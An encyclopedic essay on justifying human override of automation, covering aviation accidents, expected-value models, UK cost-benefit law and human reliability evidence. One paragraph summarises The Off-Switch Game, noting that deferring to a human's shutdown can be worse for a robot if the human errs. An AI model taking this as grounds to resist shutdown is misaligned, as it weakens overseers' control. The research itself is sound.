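# Justifying human override of automated systems: expected value, principle and safety certification

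## Human override and the reasons given for it

Human override is a person's action that takes precedence over what an automated system is doing or is about to do. A factory worker who hits an emergency stop overrides a machine, and so does a pilot who switches off an autopilot that is flying the wrong course. Safety rules for aircraft, reactors, spacecraft, road vehicles and industrial machinery often require designers to provide a means of override. Meeting this requirement adds expense and weight, and it also lets people interfere with automation that is working properly. Engineers, regulators and philosophers defend the requirement for different reasons, which do not all support the same rules.

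On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false readings to the flight control computers. Some were readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. The computers pitched the aircraft nose down. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled the sidestick back almost to the stop and nothing happened, according to AIN (2017), which interviewed him. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008* records that the aircraft responded normally to the stick only a little later. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, states that it injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

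Four months later another pilot pulled back against automation, but this was a wrongful override, meaning that the automation was acting correctly. A Colgan Air turboprop had slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and its stick pusher, a device that drives the control column forward when a stall is near, began to lower the nose. Designers build stick pushers so that pilots can overpower them, as FlightGlobal noted in its coverage of the accident. The captain did so, pulling the column fully back and stalling the wing beyond recovery. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one on the ground, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Bombardier DHC-8-400*.

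The two pilots made nearly the same movement. A designer has to decide how much authority to give that movement long before anyone knows whether the pilot or the automation will be right in a particular case. Why should the design ever let a person override the automation?

### Forms of override

The case for human override depends partly on the kind of override, because some kinds demand much more of the person than others. Stopping a machine is the least demanding, since pressing an emergency stop takes almost no skill and about as long as reaching the button. It helps only where the machine is safe once stopped, as most factory presses are, but an airliner in flight is not.

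Starting a safety function by hand can be just as easy physically. A reactor operator who sees that an automatic shutdown has failed to begin may need only to turn a switch. Knowing when to act is harder. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) recount in *Humans in the Loop* that at Three Mile Island in 1979, the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The controls worked, but the staff misunderstood the plant's condition and took steps that uncovered the core.

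Someone who vetoes an action blocks it before it takes effect, which requires judgment more than manual skill. The person has time to think if the system waits for approval, but only as much time as its designers allowed if it proceeds unless someone objects. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a veto that leaves time to think, in which a patient or clinician could demand that a professional review the system's output before anyone acts on it.

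Disengaging automation takes one press of a button, but the person who presses it then has to do the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this transfer a handover in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and point out that it is safe only if the person already understands the situation. Someone who has been half-watching a screen for two hours may not understand it well enough to take over safely.

Steering directly is the most demanding form. It is manual control, in which the person's input bypasses the automation instead of selecting from the options it offers. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard for human factors, warns of trouble when none of the automated options fits the situation and the user has no others. But manual control requires practice, which automation removes. The FAA acknowledges in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) that pilots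 who routinely rely on automated systems may lack the practice to do the task when those systems are unavailable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same point to AI agents, arguing that as automation becomes more capable, people find it harder to intervene reliably, and that it leaves them least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

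We can therefore learn little about one form of override from evidence about another. For example, a trial in which workers reach a stop button in time gives no reason to expect that a pilot can take manual control at night from a system that has flown the aircraft for hours.

Automation can also overrule the person. Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, set out what this would require. The operator keeps final authority until the risk becomes grave. Meanwhile, the system monitors the vehicle, predicts near-term risk, computes a way out and warns the operator if there is time. It takes over at the last moment and only to restore a safe state. One of Atkins's cases is an aircraft that a pilot is about to fly into the ground. The pilots' federation IFALPA, by contrast, says in *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy* that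 pilots must be able to override or disengage such systems instantly and must keep ultimate authority. A stick pusher lies between these positions because it acts against the pilot but the pilot can still override it.

Designers can also leave out override. The FAA framework sorts automated tasks into four categories, and in the last, "autonomous", the pilot has no means of performing the task. A designer who removes the override has more to show about the automation. The FAA says such automation must identify and carry out the right behavior in every possible operating condition, because nobody can step in.

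### Expected value, cost-benefit analysis and certification

Three ideas from safety engineering recur in arguments about override. One is expected value, the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that in a given year a fleet of vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency in which an override saves 100 lives, and a 1 in 100 chance of a wrongful override that kills four people. In expectation, override then saves 0.1 lives a year (100 × 0.001) and causes 0.04 deaths (4 × 0.01), for a net saving of 0.06 lives a year.

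If the chance of a wrongful override is instead 3 in 100, the expected loss rises to 0.12 and the same override causes a net loss of 0.02 lives a year, even though the dramatic rescue is unchanged. The result depends on a small probability that is easy to get wrong. A fuller formula would contain several such probabilities, such as how often the automation fails and how often the person notices.

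Cost-benefit analysis extends the comparison to everything else that people gain or lose from a feature. For an override, this includes hardware, weight, training and slower operation as well as deaths and injuries. An override may save lives on average and still fail the analysis if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Cost-benefit was already one of five criteria for choosing automation that Edwards proposed in 1977, according to a review of aviation guidelines by MITRE (2021), a US research organization. The other four were engineering feasibility, reliability, accuracy and commercial competition, and none of the five concerns responsibility or consent.

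Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the safety requirements for its use. A certified design can still fail, but aviation rules require any failure to be rare enough for its severity. The ATSB concluded that the flaw in the Airbus software met this requirement, even though it had injured 119 people. Investigators classed its effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and it had disturbed an aircraft's path only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

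Certifiers also do a narrower job than cost-benefit analysts, because they check a design against existing requirements. If a requirement calls for an override, the applicant supplies it, and the reason for it may not appear in the finding. The usual methods also measure override poorly. The FAA concedes that traditional ways of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance, which accounts for most of the benefit and harm of an override.

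### Three kinds of justification

A cost-benefit justification holds that override is warranted because its expected benefits, including the harm it averts, outweigh its costs. Gaube and colleagues build harm reduction into their definition of human oversight and measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight that increases harm is ineffective by this definition, and they warn that this happens because overseers miss errors and sometimes add errors and biases of their own.

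Figures from Michigan are an example of the evidence that can support such a justification. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers added. Still, the figures suggest that reviewers helped a good deal but let through many false accusations.

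A precautionary justification holds that designers should provide an override because nobody can know the relevant probabilities well enough to calculate that it is unnecessary. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a study for NASA, gave the classic version for aviation. Aircraft sometimes fail in ways that no one predicted, as when an engine failed catastrophically on a United Airlines DC-10 in 1989, and automation can too. People can reason under uncertainty and by analogy with past experience, so they may cope with a failure that the designers never imagined.

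The Qantas accident fits this argument fairly well. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the air data unit missed the fault, which has appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. Before it first appeared, nobody could have estimated its probability, because nobody knew it existed. The FAA (2020) raised a related doubt in a set of slides on automation, asking how anyone can automate what pilots do without knowing all the ways they contribute to safety. But if nobody knows how often strange failures will occur, nobody knows how often people will respond to them wrongly either, and anyone making a precautionary argument has to explain why the first unknown should count for more.

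A value-based justification holds that people are entitled to some human control even if it makes the system somewhat less safe, for instance because somebody must answer for the outcome or because those at risk never consented to trust a machine. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators may want a person to play in an automated decision. Two of them, correcting errors and serving as a backstop when the automation breaks down, are meant to reduce harm. Others serve different purposes, such as giving reasons to the people affected, respecting their dignity, or making it possible to hold someone to account. Crootof and colleagues note that a regulator may want a person involved for these purposes regardless of performance.

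The cost-benefit and precautionary justifications are both based on reducing deaths and injuries, but they differ in how much they assume anyone can know. Only a value-based justification can support an override that is known to raise the risk.

### The test question

The justifications for requiring a human override differ in whether they would still hold if the override were proven to cause more deaths than it prevents. A cost-benefit justification would fail unless the override brought some other benefit large enough to outweigh the extra deaths. A precautionary justification would also fail, because it rests entirely on the lack of the knowledge that the proof would supply. Its defenders may reply that no evidence could ever cover failures that nobody has imagined. They may be right, but that is a reason to doubt that such proof will be found, and their justification would still fail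 if it were.

The closest precedent for the question comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns supposed that such weapons could obey the laws of war and be proven to save lives overall. He asked whether it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and held that if it is, no level of technical competence could justify their use. Heyns (2017) later predicted that this question would keep coming up in the debate. His argument is an example of a purely value-based position that accepts more deaths as a consequence. It does not transfer easily to a cockpit or a control room, where the automation is there to keep people alive and nobody has delegated a decision to kill.

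Passing the test is a matter of degree. Someone might accept one additional death in a decade to keep human control, but not a hundred. They would then have to say where the limit lies and justify it to passengers, patients and bystanders, who would bear much of the risk without operating the system themselves.

Many documents give no clear answer because they offer two reasons at once. The FAA design standard says that automation must never remove the user from command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. Both reasons come from Billings, who treated the pilot's responsibility as an axiom and the unpredictability of failures as a compelling practical reason. Proof that human override causes more deaths would defeat the second reason but might not affect the first. US rules hold the pilot in command legally responsible however much automation is in use, as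 Amy Pritchett observed in a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, but legislators can change that. The FAA slides of 2020 include the questions of who should be responsible if the pilot is not, and how the answer would affect the design.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* similarly mixes its reasons. It calls human override a fundamental patient safety requirement, which suggests the aim is to reduce harm. It also holds that a system without human override falls below a basic standard of responsible practice "regardless of the system's technical performance". If clinician review turned out to kill more patients than it saved, safety would be a reason against the requirement, and its supporters would need to defend it as something patients are owed.

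Under the FAA's design standard, automation should not be able to block a user's action without leaving some means of override, unless the user has too little time to decide. This exception follows if the rule's purpose is to reduce harm. Someone who defends human control on principle could also accept it, on the ground that nobody controls an event that is over before they can think. That position is harder to defend when a person has enough time and understands the situation, but still does worse than the machine on average.

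## The expected-value calculation for an override

A person or machine watching for a danger can miss it or react when it is not there. The person may make fewer mistakes of one kind than the machine and more of the other, so judging which does better on average requires a way to combine the two. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a simple one for failure detection. Its criterion uses the prior probability of a failure, the rates at which the human and the automation miss failures or raise false alarms, and the losses and gains from wrong and right decisions.

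### Choosing between a person and a machine

Suppose that a plant fails on a fraction q of occasions. A candidate for the job, human or machine, misses a fraction m of the failures and raises a false alarm on a fraction a of the occasions when nothing is wrong. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the cost of getting that decision right. The candidate's expected loss per occasion is

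q × m × M + (1 − q) × a × A

We calculate this for the person and for the machine and choose whichever has the smaller loss. If the person misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, subtracting one loss from the other shows that the person is the better choice when

(reduction in miss rate) ÷ (increase in false-alarm rate) > ((1 − q) ÷ q) × (A ÷ M)

For example, suppose the plant fails on 1 occasion in 10,000 and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The right-hand side is then about 10. If the automation misses 20% of failures and the person misses 5%, the person reduces the miss rate by 15 percentage points, and is the better choice only if they raise the false-alarm rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

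A candidate with fewer misses and fewer false alarms is better regardless of the costs and how rare failures are. If both candidates raise false alarms equally often, only the misses matter. As failures become rarer, with the costs unchanged, the right-hand side grows without limit and false alarms determine which candidate is better, because a false alarm is the only possible mistake on nearly every occasion. A very costly miss has the opposite effect. Aviation and nuclear power combine very rare failures with very costly misses, so intuition is a poor guide there.

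Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. Decision theorists often consider one that favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This criterion helps little in deciding whether to include an override, since the worst outcome is an accident either way.

### From a choice of watcher to an override

An override leaves the automation in charge, so the failures the person has to detect are the automation's own errors. Let p be the chance that the automation errs in a given operation, h the chance that the person catches the error and prevents the accident, and f the chance of a wrongful override when there is no error. Assume for now that an uncaught error and a wrongful override each cause one accident of the same severity.

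Without an override, the expected number of accidents per operation is p. With one, it is p(1 − h) from the errors that the person fails to catch, plus (1 − p)f from the wrongful overrides. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the accidents avoided per operation:

ph − (1 − p)f

The earlier criterion gives the same result if we treat automation without an override as a monitor that misses all its own errors and never raises a false alarm. The override breaks even when f = ph ÷ (1 − p), which is almost exactly f = ph because p is tiny in any system that an authority would certify. To at least break even, a person can wrongly override the system about as often as they rescue it, but no more often.

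If automation errs once in a million operations and a person catches 80% of its errors, then in ten million operations the automation errs ten times and the person prevents eight accidents. If the person also makes one wrongful override in those ten million operations, allowing overrides prevents a net total of about seven accidents. If they make one in every million operations, they cause ten accidents while preventing eight, so allowing overrides adds about two. Both rates of wrongful override are so low that a person might work a whole career without making one.

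The break-even point can also be expressed as the share of people's interventions that are correct. When the two kinds of accident are equally bad, an override reduces accidents only if this share is more than half. It is eight in nine in the favorable case but only eight in 18 in the unfavorable one. An investigator with good records of interventions can check the share without knowing p, h or f separately, although the records have to show what would have happened without each intervention.

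The term h is the chance that the person notices the error, understands it, chooses an action that works and takes it in time. It depends partly on where the person's information comes from. Even for an alert person, h may be close to zero if a faulty sensor misleads the automation and also drives the display that the person reads. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

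The assumption of equal harm often fails. If a wrongful override does k times as much harm as an uncaught error, the break-even rate becomes roughly ph ÷ k. A wrongful emergency stop on a packaging line may lose only a few minutes of production, so k might be 0.001 or less. With k at 0.001 and the same p and h, people could press the button wrongly in 8 of every 10,000 operations before the override did more harm than good. For a pilot who wrongly overpowers a stick pusher, k is close to 1.

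### Why better automation leaves less room for error

If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, so that it errs once in ten million operations, the break-even rate of wrongful override also falls tenfold, from 8 in ten million to 0.8 in ten million. A person who makes one wrongful override in ten million operations previously prevented a net seven accidents over those operations, but now prevents 0.8 of an accident and causes one. The person is as skilled as before, but there are fewer errors to catch and practically as many correct operations to spoil.

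Accidents still fall from three to 1.2 per ten million operations, but without the override they would fall to one. In practice h may drop as well, since people who seldom take over lose the skill. A designer can reduce f with a guarded switch or a confirmation step, but these also delay justified overrides and so reduce h.

The two rates are also linked by the operator's own judgment. In signal detection theory, which Sheridan and Parasuraman took as their model, an observer sets a threshold for how much evidence to act on. A lower threshold catches more real signals but produces more false alarms. A hesitant operator might catch half of the errors and make one wrongful override in 100 million operations. With the original automation, that would avoid about five accidents in ten million operations, compared with seven for the operator in the worked example. An operator trained to intervene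 at the slightest doubt might catch 95% of the errors but make one wrongful override in a million operations, which would add half an accident per ten million. The best threshold lies between these extremes, and it rises as the automation improves.

Alarms complicate this further because they influence when people act. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an automated monitor and a human one as a single detection system, in which the human checks the evidence after an alarm. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the automated monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, and that the pair's performance is highly sensitive to how the human's strategy interacts with the threshold. So h and f depend on the alarm's threshold as well as on the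 pilot or operator.

### Option value, and when an option does harm

An override is an option, which has value because its holder can decide later, with more information than the designers had. An operator may smell smoke or see that a runway is blocked. Let G be the gain from overriding in a given situation, so that G is negative when the automation is right. Someone with perfect judgment would override only when G was positive, so on average they could not lose from having the option, as long as it cost nothing to provide.

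An override can add two accidents in ten million operations if the person obeys a warning light every time it comes on. Suppose the light comes on in 80% of the automation's errors and also, by mistake, in one of every million correct operations. In ten million operations it comes on about 18 times, and the automation is wrong in only eight of them. Obeying the light every time therefore prevents about eight accidents and causes about ten. A person who knew these figures would ignore the light, because the automation is more likely to be right than wrong even when the light is on, and the override would then have no effect. The person may obey the light because nobody has told them how rare real errors are. The designer could explain this to them or improve the light. Removing the override makes sense only if both of these fail.

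An option can also do harm when its holder has good judgment but too little time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an expected-loss model of an aircraft whose engine fails, or seems to fail, during the takeoff run. Below a critical speed, V1, the crew should stop, and above it they should continue and then make an emergency landing. They have one or two seconds to recognize the alert, analyze the situation, decide and begin to act. In the model, the alert can be false, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the losses from mistakes and delays vary with circumstances.

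Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. Giving the pilot authority throughout would require a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of leaving the pilot to work out what "Engine failure" means at that speed. In later experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, but it refutes the general claim that leaving the final decision to a person can never make the expected outcome worse.

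Asking for an operator's consent can itself take time and add to their mental load. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, which compared three designs. The automation either waited for the operator's approval before each action, acted unless the operator vetoed the action within a limited time, or acted and then informed the operator. The veto design had the shortest expected time to complete the procedure, and informing the operator afterwards placed the least mental load on them. Waiting for approval was best on neither measure. The simulation did not measure how often the operator would have stopped a mistake, which is the intended benefit of requiring approval.

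*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, formalizes a similar argument. In the game, a robot is unsure whether an action would benefit a person. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, deferring has at least as high an expected value as the other two choices, because the person will allow a beneficial action and stop a harmful one. Deferring has no advantage if the robot is already certain about the action, and it can be worse than the alternatives if the person makes enough mistakes.

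The designer has a further kind of option value. Suppose the automation is new, and its error rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The person catches 80% of errors and makes a wrongful override once in a million operations. Over ten million operations, the override avoids 70 accidents at the higher error rate and adds about nine at the lower rate. On average it avoids about 30, so the designer should include it. If experience could later reveal the true rate, and the operator could then disable a harmful override, the average number of accidents avoided would rise to 35.

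Adding an override later is usually harder than disabling one. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises its inspectors that a measure may be reasonable in a new plant but not in an old one, partly because retrofitting is more expensive. Designers therefore have some reason to include an override while they are still unsure of the automation. That reason weakens as they learn more, and it does not apply if regulators or unions would stop them from removing the override.

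### Putting a price on the deaths avoided

An override that makes a system safer may still not be worth its cost. In the favorable case, a wrongful override occurs once in ten million operations. A fleet that carries out 100,000 operations a year completes two million in 20 years. Over that period the override avoids 1.4 accidents, or 2.8 deaths if each accident kills two people.

British officials compare these deaths with a cost by using the value of preventing a fatality. It represents what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to avoid one expected death. A regulator implies a figure every time it accepts or rejects a safety measure, even if it refuses to state one, which is a difficulty for people who object to pricing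 risk at all.

The official figure changes with prices and incomes. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Transport used £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 July 2002*). HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still gives a 2003 figure of £1,336,800, which covers medical costs, lost output and the human cost. The checklist doubles this figure for deaths from cancer. The figure for a current appraisal comes from the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), last updated in November 2026. A round £2 million is enough to show how the calculation works.

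At £2 million each, 2.8 deaths avoided are worth £5.6 million. If the override costs £20 million to design, install and maintain, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the cost is about 3.6 times the benefit. It would pass if preventing a fatality were valued at more than about £7.1 million, which is not an absurd figure. The London Economic reported on an academic study that argued for raising the value then in use from about £1.8 million to £8.59 million. At that value, the override's benefits would be about £24 million, which exceeds its cost.

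The ratio of cost to benefit also depends on timing. HSE recommends discounting future costs by 3.5% a year but future health and safety benefits by only 1.5%, because people value safety more as they become richer. Spread evenly over 20 years, the £5.6 million of benefits is worth about £4.8 million today. If the owner pays the whole £20 million at the start, the cost is more than four times the benefit. If the owner instead pays £1 million a year, the discounted cost is about £14.2 million, just under three times the benefit.

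HSE also deducts the value of avoided damage from the cost of a measure. If each accident would also destroy equipment worth £5 million, avoiding 1.4 accidents saves £7 million. The net cost of the override falls to £13 million before any discounting, or 2.3 times the benefit.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British law requires employers to protect people from risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which differs from the ordinary test. The leading authority on that phrase is the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners traveled. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must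 weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner would succeed only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

HSE treats this as a bias on the side of safety. An owner can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and HSE believes that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit may be before it counts as gross. The owner's finances are irrelevant, so a struggling company cannot refuse a measure that a rich one would have to take.

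HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others, but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that the disproportion factor, the number by which the benefit is multiplied, would be more than 10, so it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000. Even with a factor of 10, the sum is small because an explosion is so unlikely.

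There is no formula for the factor. HSE's rules of thumb, which go back to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The override in the worked example costs 3.6 times its benefit. By these rules, the owner could refuse it if the people at risk were workers or members of the public who each faced a low risk, but would have to install it if they were members of the public who faced a high risk.

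Whether a risk is high depends partly on how many people share it. Without the override, the fleet's accidents would kill one person every five years on average. If a million passengers share this risk equally, each has a 1 in 5 million chance of dying in a given year. That is below one in a million, the level that HSE's framework treats as broadly acceptable for the public, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a review for the UK government (Fingleton, 2025). If 2,000 people who live beside a site share the same risk equally, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is 100 times the broadly acceptable level. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would treat the two cases alike because the expected deaths are equal.

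HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. An override could therefore pass the test in an airliner but not in a delivery van, even if it avoided the same number of deaths per pound in each.

The gross disproportion factor gives safety extra weight against money, so it does not justify an override that makes a system less safe. Under HSE's guidance, if a measure creates new risk from the same hazard, the owner must subtract that risk from the benefit before comparing it with the cost. This applies to wrongful overrides that cause the same kind of crash as the automation's errors. When the person makes a wrongful override once in a million operations, the net benefit is negative, so there is no safety gain for the factor to multiply.

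An owner also cannot use the calculation to avoid established good practice. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against a statutory duty. It accepts one against a recognized precaution only if the alternative is clearly at least as effective. Where an override is already standard, as an emergency stop is on many machines, the owner will rarely get as far as calculating the ratio. American nuclear regulation goes further in one respect by excluding cost from the decision on what adequate protection requires.

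The future of the British test is uncertain. In a 2011 Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, and Fingleton found that people disagree about whether this remark is binding. Fingleton recommended replacing the test with one of proportionality, which would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost of the measure and whether it might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), of the law firm Burges Salmon, notes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the wording is substantively identical to the firm's own proposal. Under such a test, the owner in the worked example would find it much easier to refuse the override.

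The UK government was more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and intended to finalize the change before the end of the year. In September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

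Whatever the legal test, an owner who wants to refuse an override has to show that the answer holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the owner has already used the most cautious values, HSE does not regard a cost that exceeds the limit by less than this factor as a compelling reason to refuse. A ratio of 3.6 exceeds a limit of 2 by a factor of only 1.8. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result for the £20 million override over 20 years.

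| Change to the worked example | Deaths avoided | Value at £2 million each | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | £5.6 million | 3.6 |
| Automation errs three times as often | 9.2 | £18.4 million | 1.1 |
| Automation errs a third as often | 0.7 | £1.3 million | 15 |
| Three times as many wrongful overrides | 2.0 | £4.0 million | 5 |
| Ten times as many wrongful overrides | −0.8 | −£1.6 million | No benefit |

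If the automation's failure rate is three times the estimate, the override nearly pays for itself, but if it is a third of the estimate, the override fails even the most generous of HSE's rules of thumb. If wrongful overrides are ten times as frequent as estimated, the override causes more harm than it prevents. Detecting that error by observation would require distinguishing one wrongful override in ten million operations from one in a million, in a fleet that completes only two million operations in its lifetime.

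## Whether the numbers can be known

The override calculation needs three probabilities: how often the automation errs (p), how often the person catches an error in time (h) and how often the person makes a wrongful override (f). The earlier worked examples assumed values for them. In practice, analysts estimate h from simulators and expert judgment and p from tests and design analysis, and they have very little evidence about f.

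### How analysts estimate human error

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that assigns probabilities to people's mistakes. Specialists have developed about fifty methods for it, many for nuclear power. Typically the analyst defines a failure, such as a crew not isolating a leaking steam generator before a deadline. The analyst then splits the task into diagnosis and execution, compares the time the crew has with the time it needs, and rates conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the procedures. Tables or formulas turn these ratings into a probability.

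Suppose a method gives 1 in 100 as the basic chance of a wrong diagnosis. Two analysts can both follow the method and reach figures that differ by a factor of ten. One thinks the situation would confuse the crew, multiplies by 5 for that and by 2 for time pressure, and gets 1 in 10. The other decides that the procedures cover the case and leaves the figure at 1 in 100.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) tested how much such judgments vary. Nine teams of analysts used four methods to predict how licensed crews would perform in three simulated accidents at an American nuclear plant. Four crews then took part in the simulations. For most of the actions, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of about 10 to 30. For the easiest action, two outliers widened the difference to a factor of about 1,000. The teams mostly ranked the actions correctly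 by difficulty, but many underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest ones. Teams that used the same method and reached similar numbers sometimes gave different reasons for them.

The crews' results are also only a rough standard of comparison. If each crew had a 50% chance of failing, all four would succeed one time in 16, so four successes cannot rule out a failure rate close to 50%.

This uncertainty matters more for some tasks than for others. If analysts estimate a 1% chance that a person fails to catch an error and the true figure is 10%, h falls from 0.99 to 0.9, and the override prevents about a tenth fewer accidents than they expected. If they estimate 5% and the true figure is 50%, it prevents just over half as many accidents as expected. Larger errors like this are most likely on hard tasks, where the teams tended to be too optimistic.

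The study cannot provide an estimate of f, because it covered only actions that the crews were supposed to take. In the worked example, the override breaks even at 8 wrongful overrides in ten million operations. A common statistical rule is that if something has not happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. An owner would therefore need about 3.75 million operations with no wrongful overrides to show that the rate is below the break-even point. The fleet in the example completes only two million in 20 years. Simulators are a poor substitute, since people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

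### What automation leaves to the person

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments on how well people notice automation failures, which give a wide range of values for h. In a 1968 simulator study, pilots on final approach missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drove the aircraft off course. A caution light reduced the misses. Some pilots who noticed a failure disconnected the wrong part of the autopilot. In a later study, people detected 70% of malfunctions when they did an engine task by hand, but fewer than 40% when they monitored automation doing it. Pilots monitoring the automation detected fewer than 60%.

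Other experiments had the opposite result. When 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility, they missed failures only in the part of the flying they were doing by hand. The engineer William Rouse's explanation, which Gawron finds plausible, is that manual control helps people notice a failure if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them. An estimate of h for one flying task may therefore not apply even to another flying task. The value of h may also change within a single task, since another of the experiments found that people detected fewer failures as the automation became more reliable.

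Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the best-known explanation of why h might fall. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Taking over is one of these tasks, and automation removes the practice that people need for it. A practiced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because something is usually wrong.

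After about half an hour, people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so operators need an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, even an alert operator cannot check that decision as it happens, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

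Bainbridge thought operators could still serve as a backup if they practiced, either by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by using simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The plants that need intervention least often may therefore need to spend the most on training, which adds to the cost of an override. Bainbridge thought very fast failures required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

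Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual. An analyst who estimated f from how often operators mistake normal behavior for a fault would have missed these interventions.

In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) draw a more radical conclusion from the same problems. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers would keep a person in active control until automation could take over a task fully and with perfect reliability. This avoids the stage at which automation does nearly everything and a person who is rarely needed has to step in when it fails. They make an exception for narrow functions that need little conscious thought or faster responses than people can give, such as traction control in cars. Designers could still use the new sensors to inform people. A car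 that can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead could instead tell the driver how fast the gap is closing and leave the braking to them.

Delay could lead to many deaths, however. Young and Stanton acknowledge models in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such models may leave out the harm done when automation makes people perform worse, and that better information for drivers would bring some of the benefits sooner. The first reply is a good one for cars that sometimes need the driver to take over, but it is weaker for cars that never do, because they have no backup driver who could perform badly.

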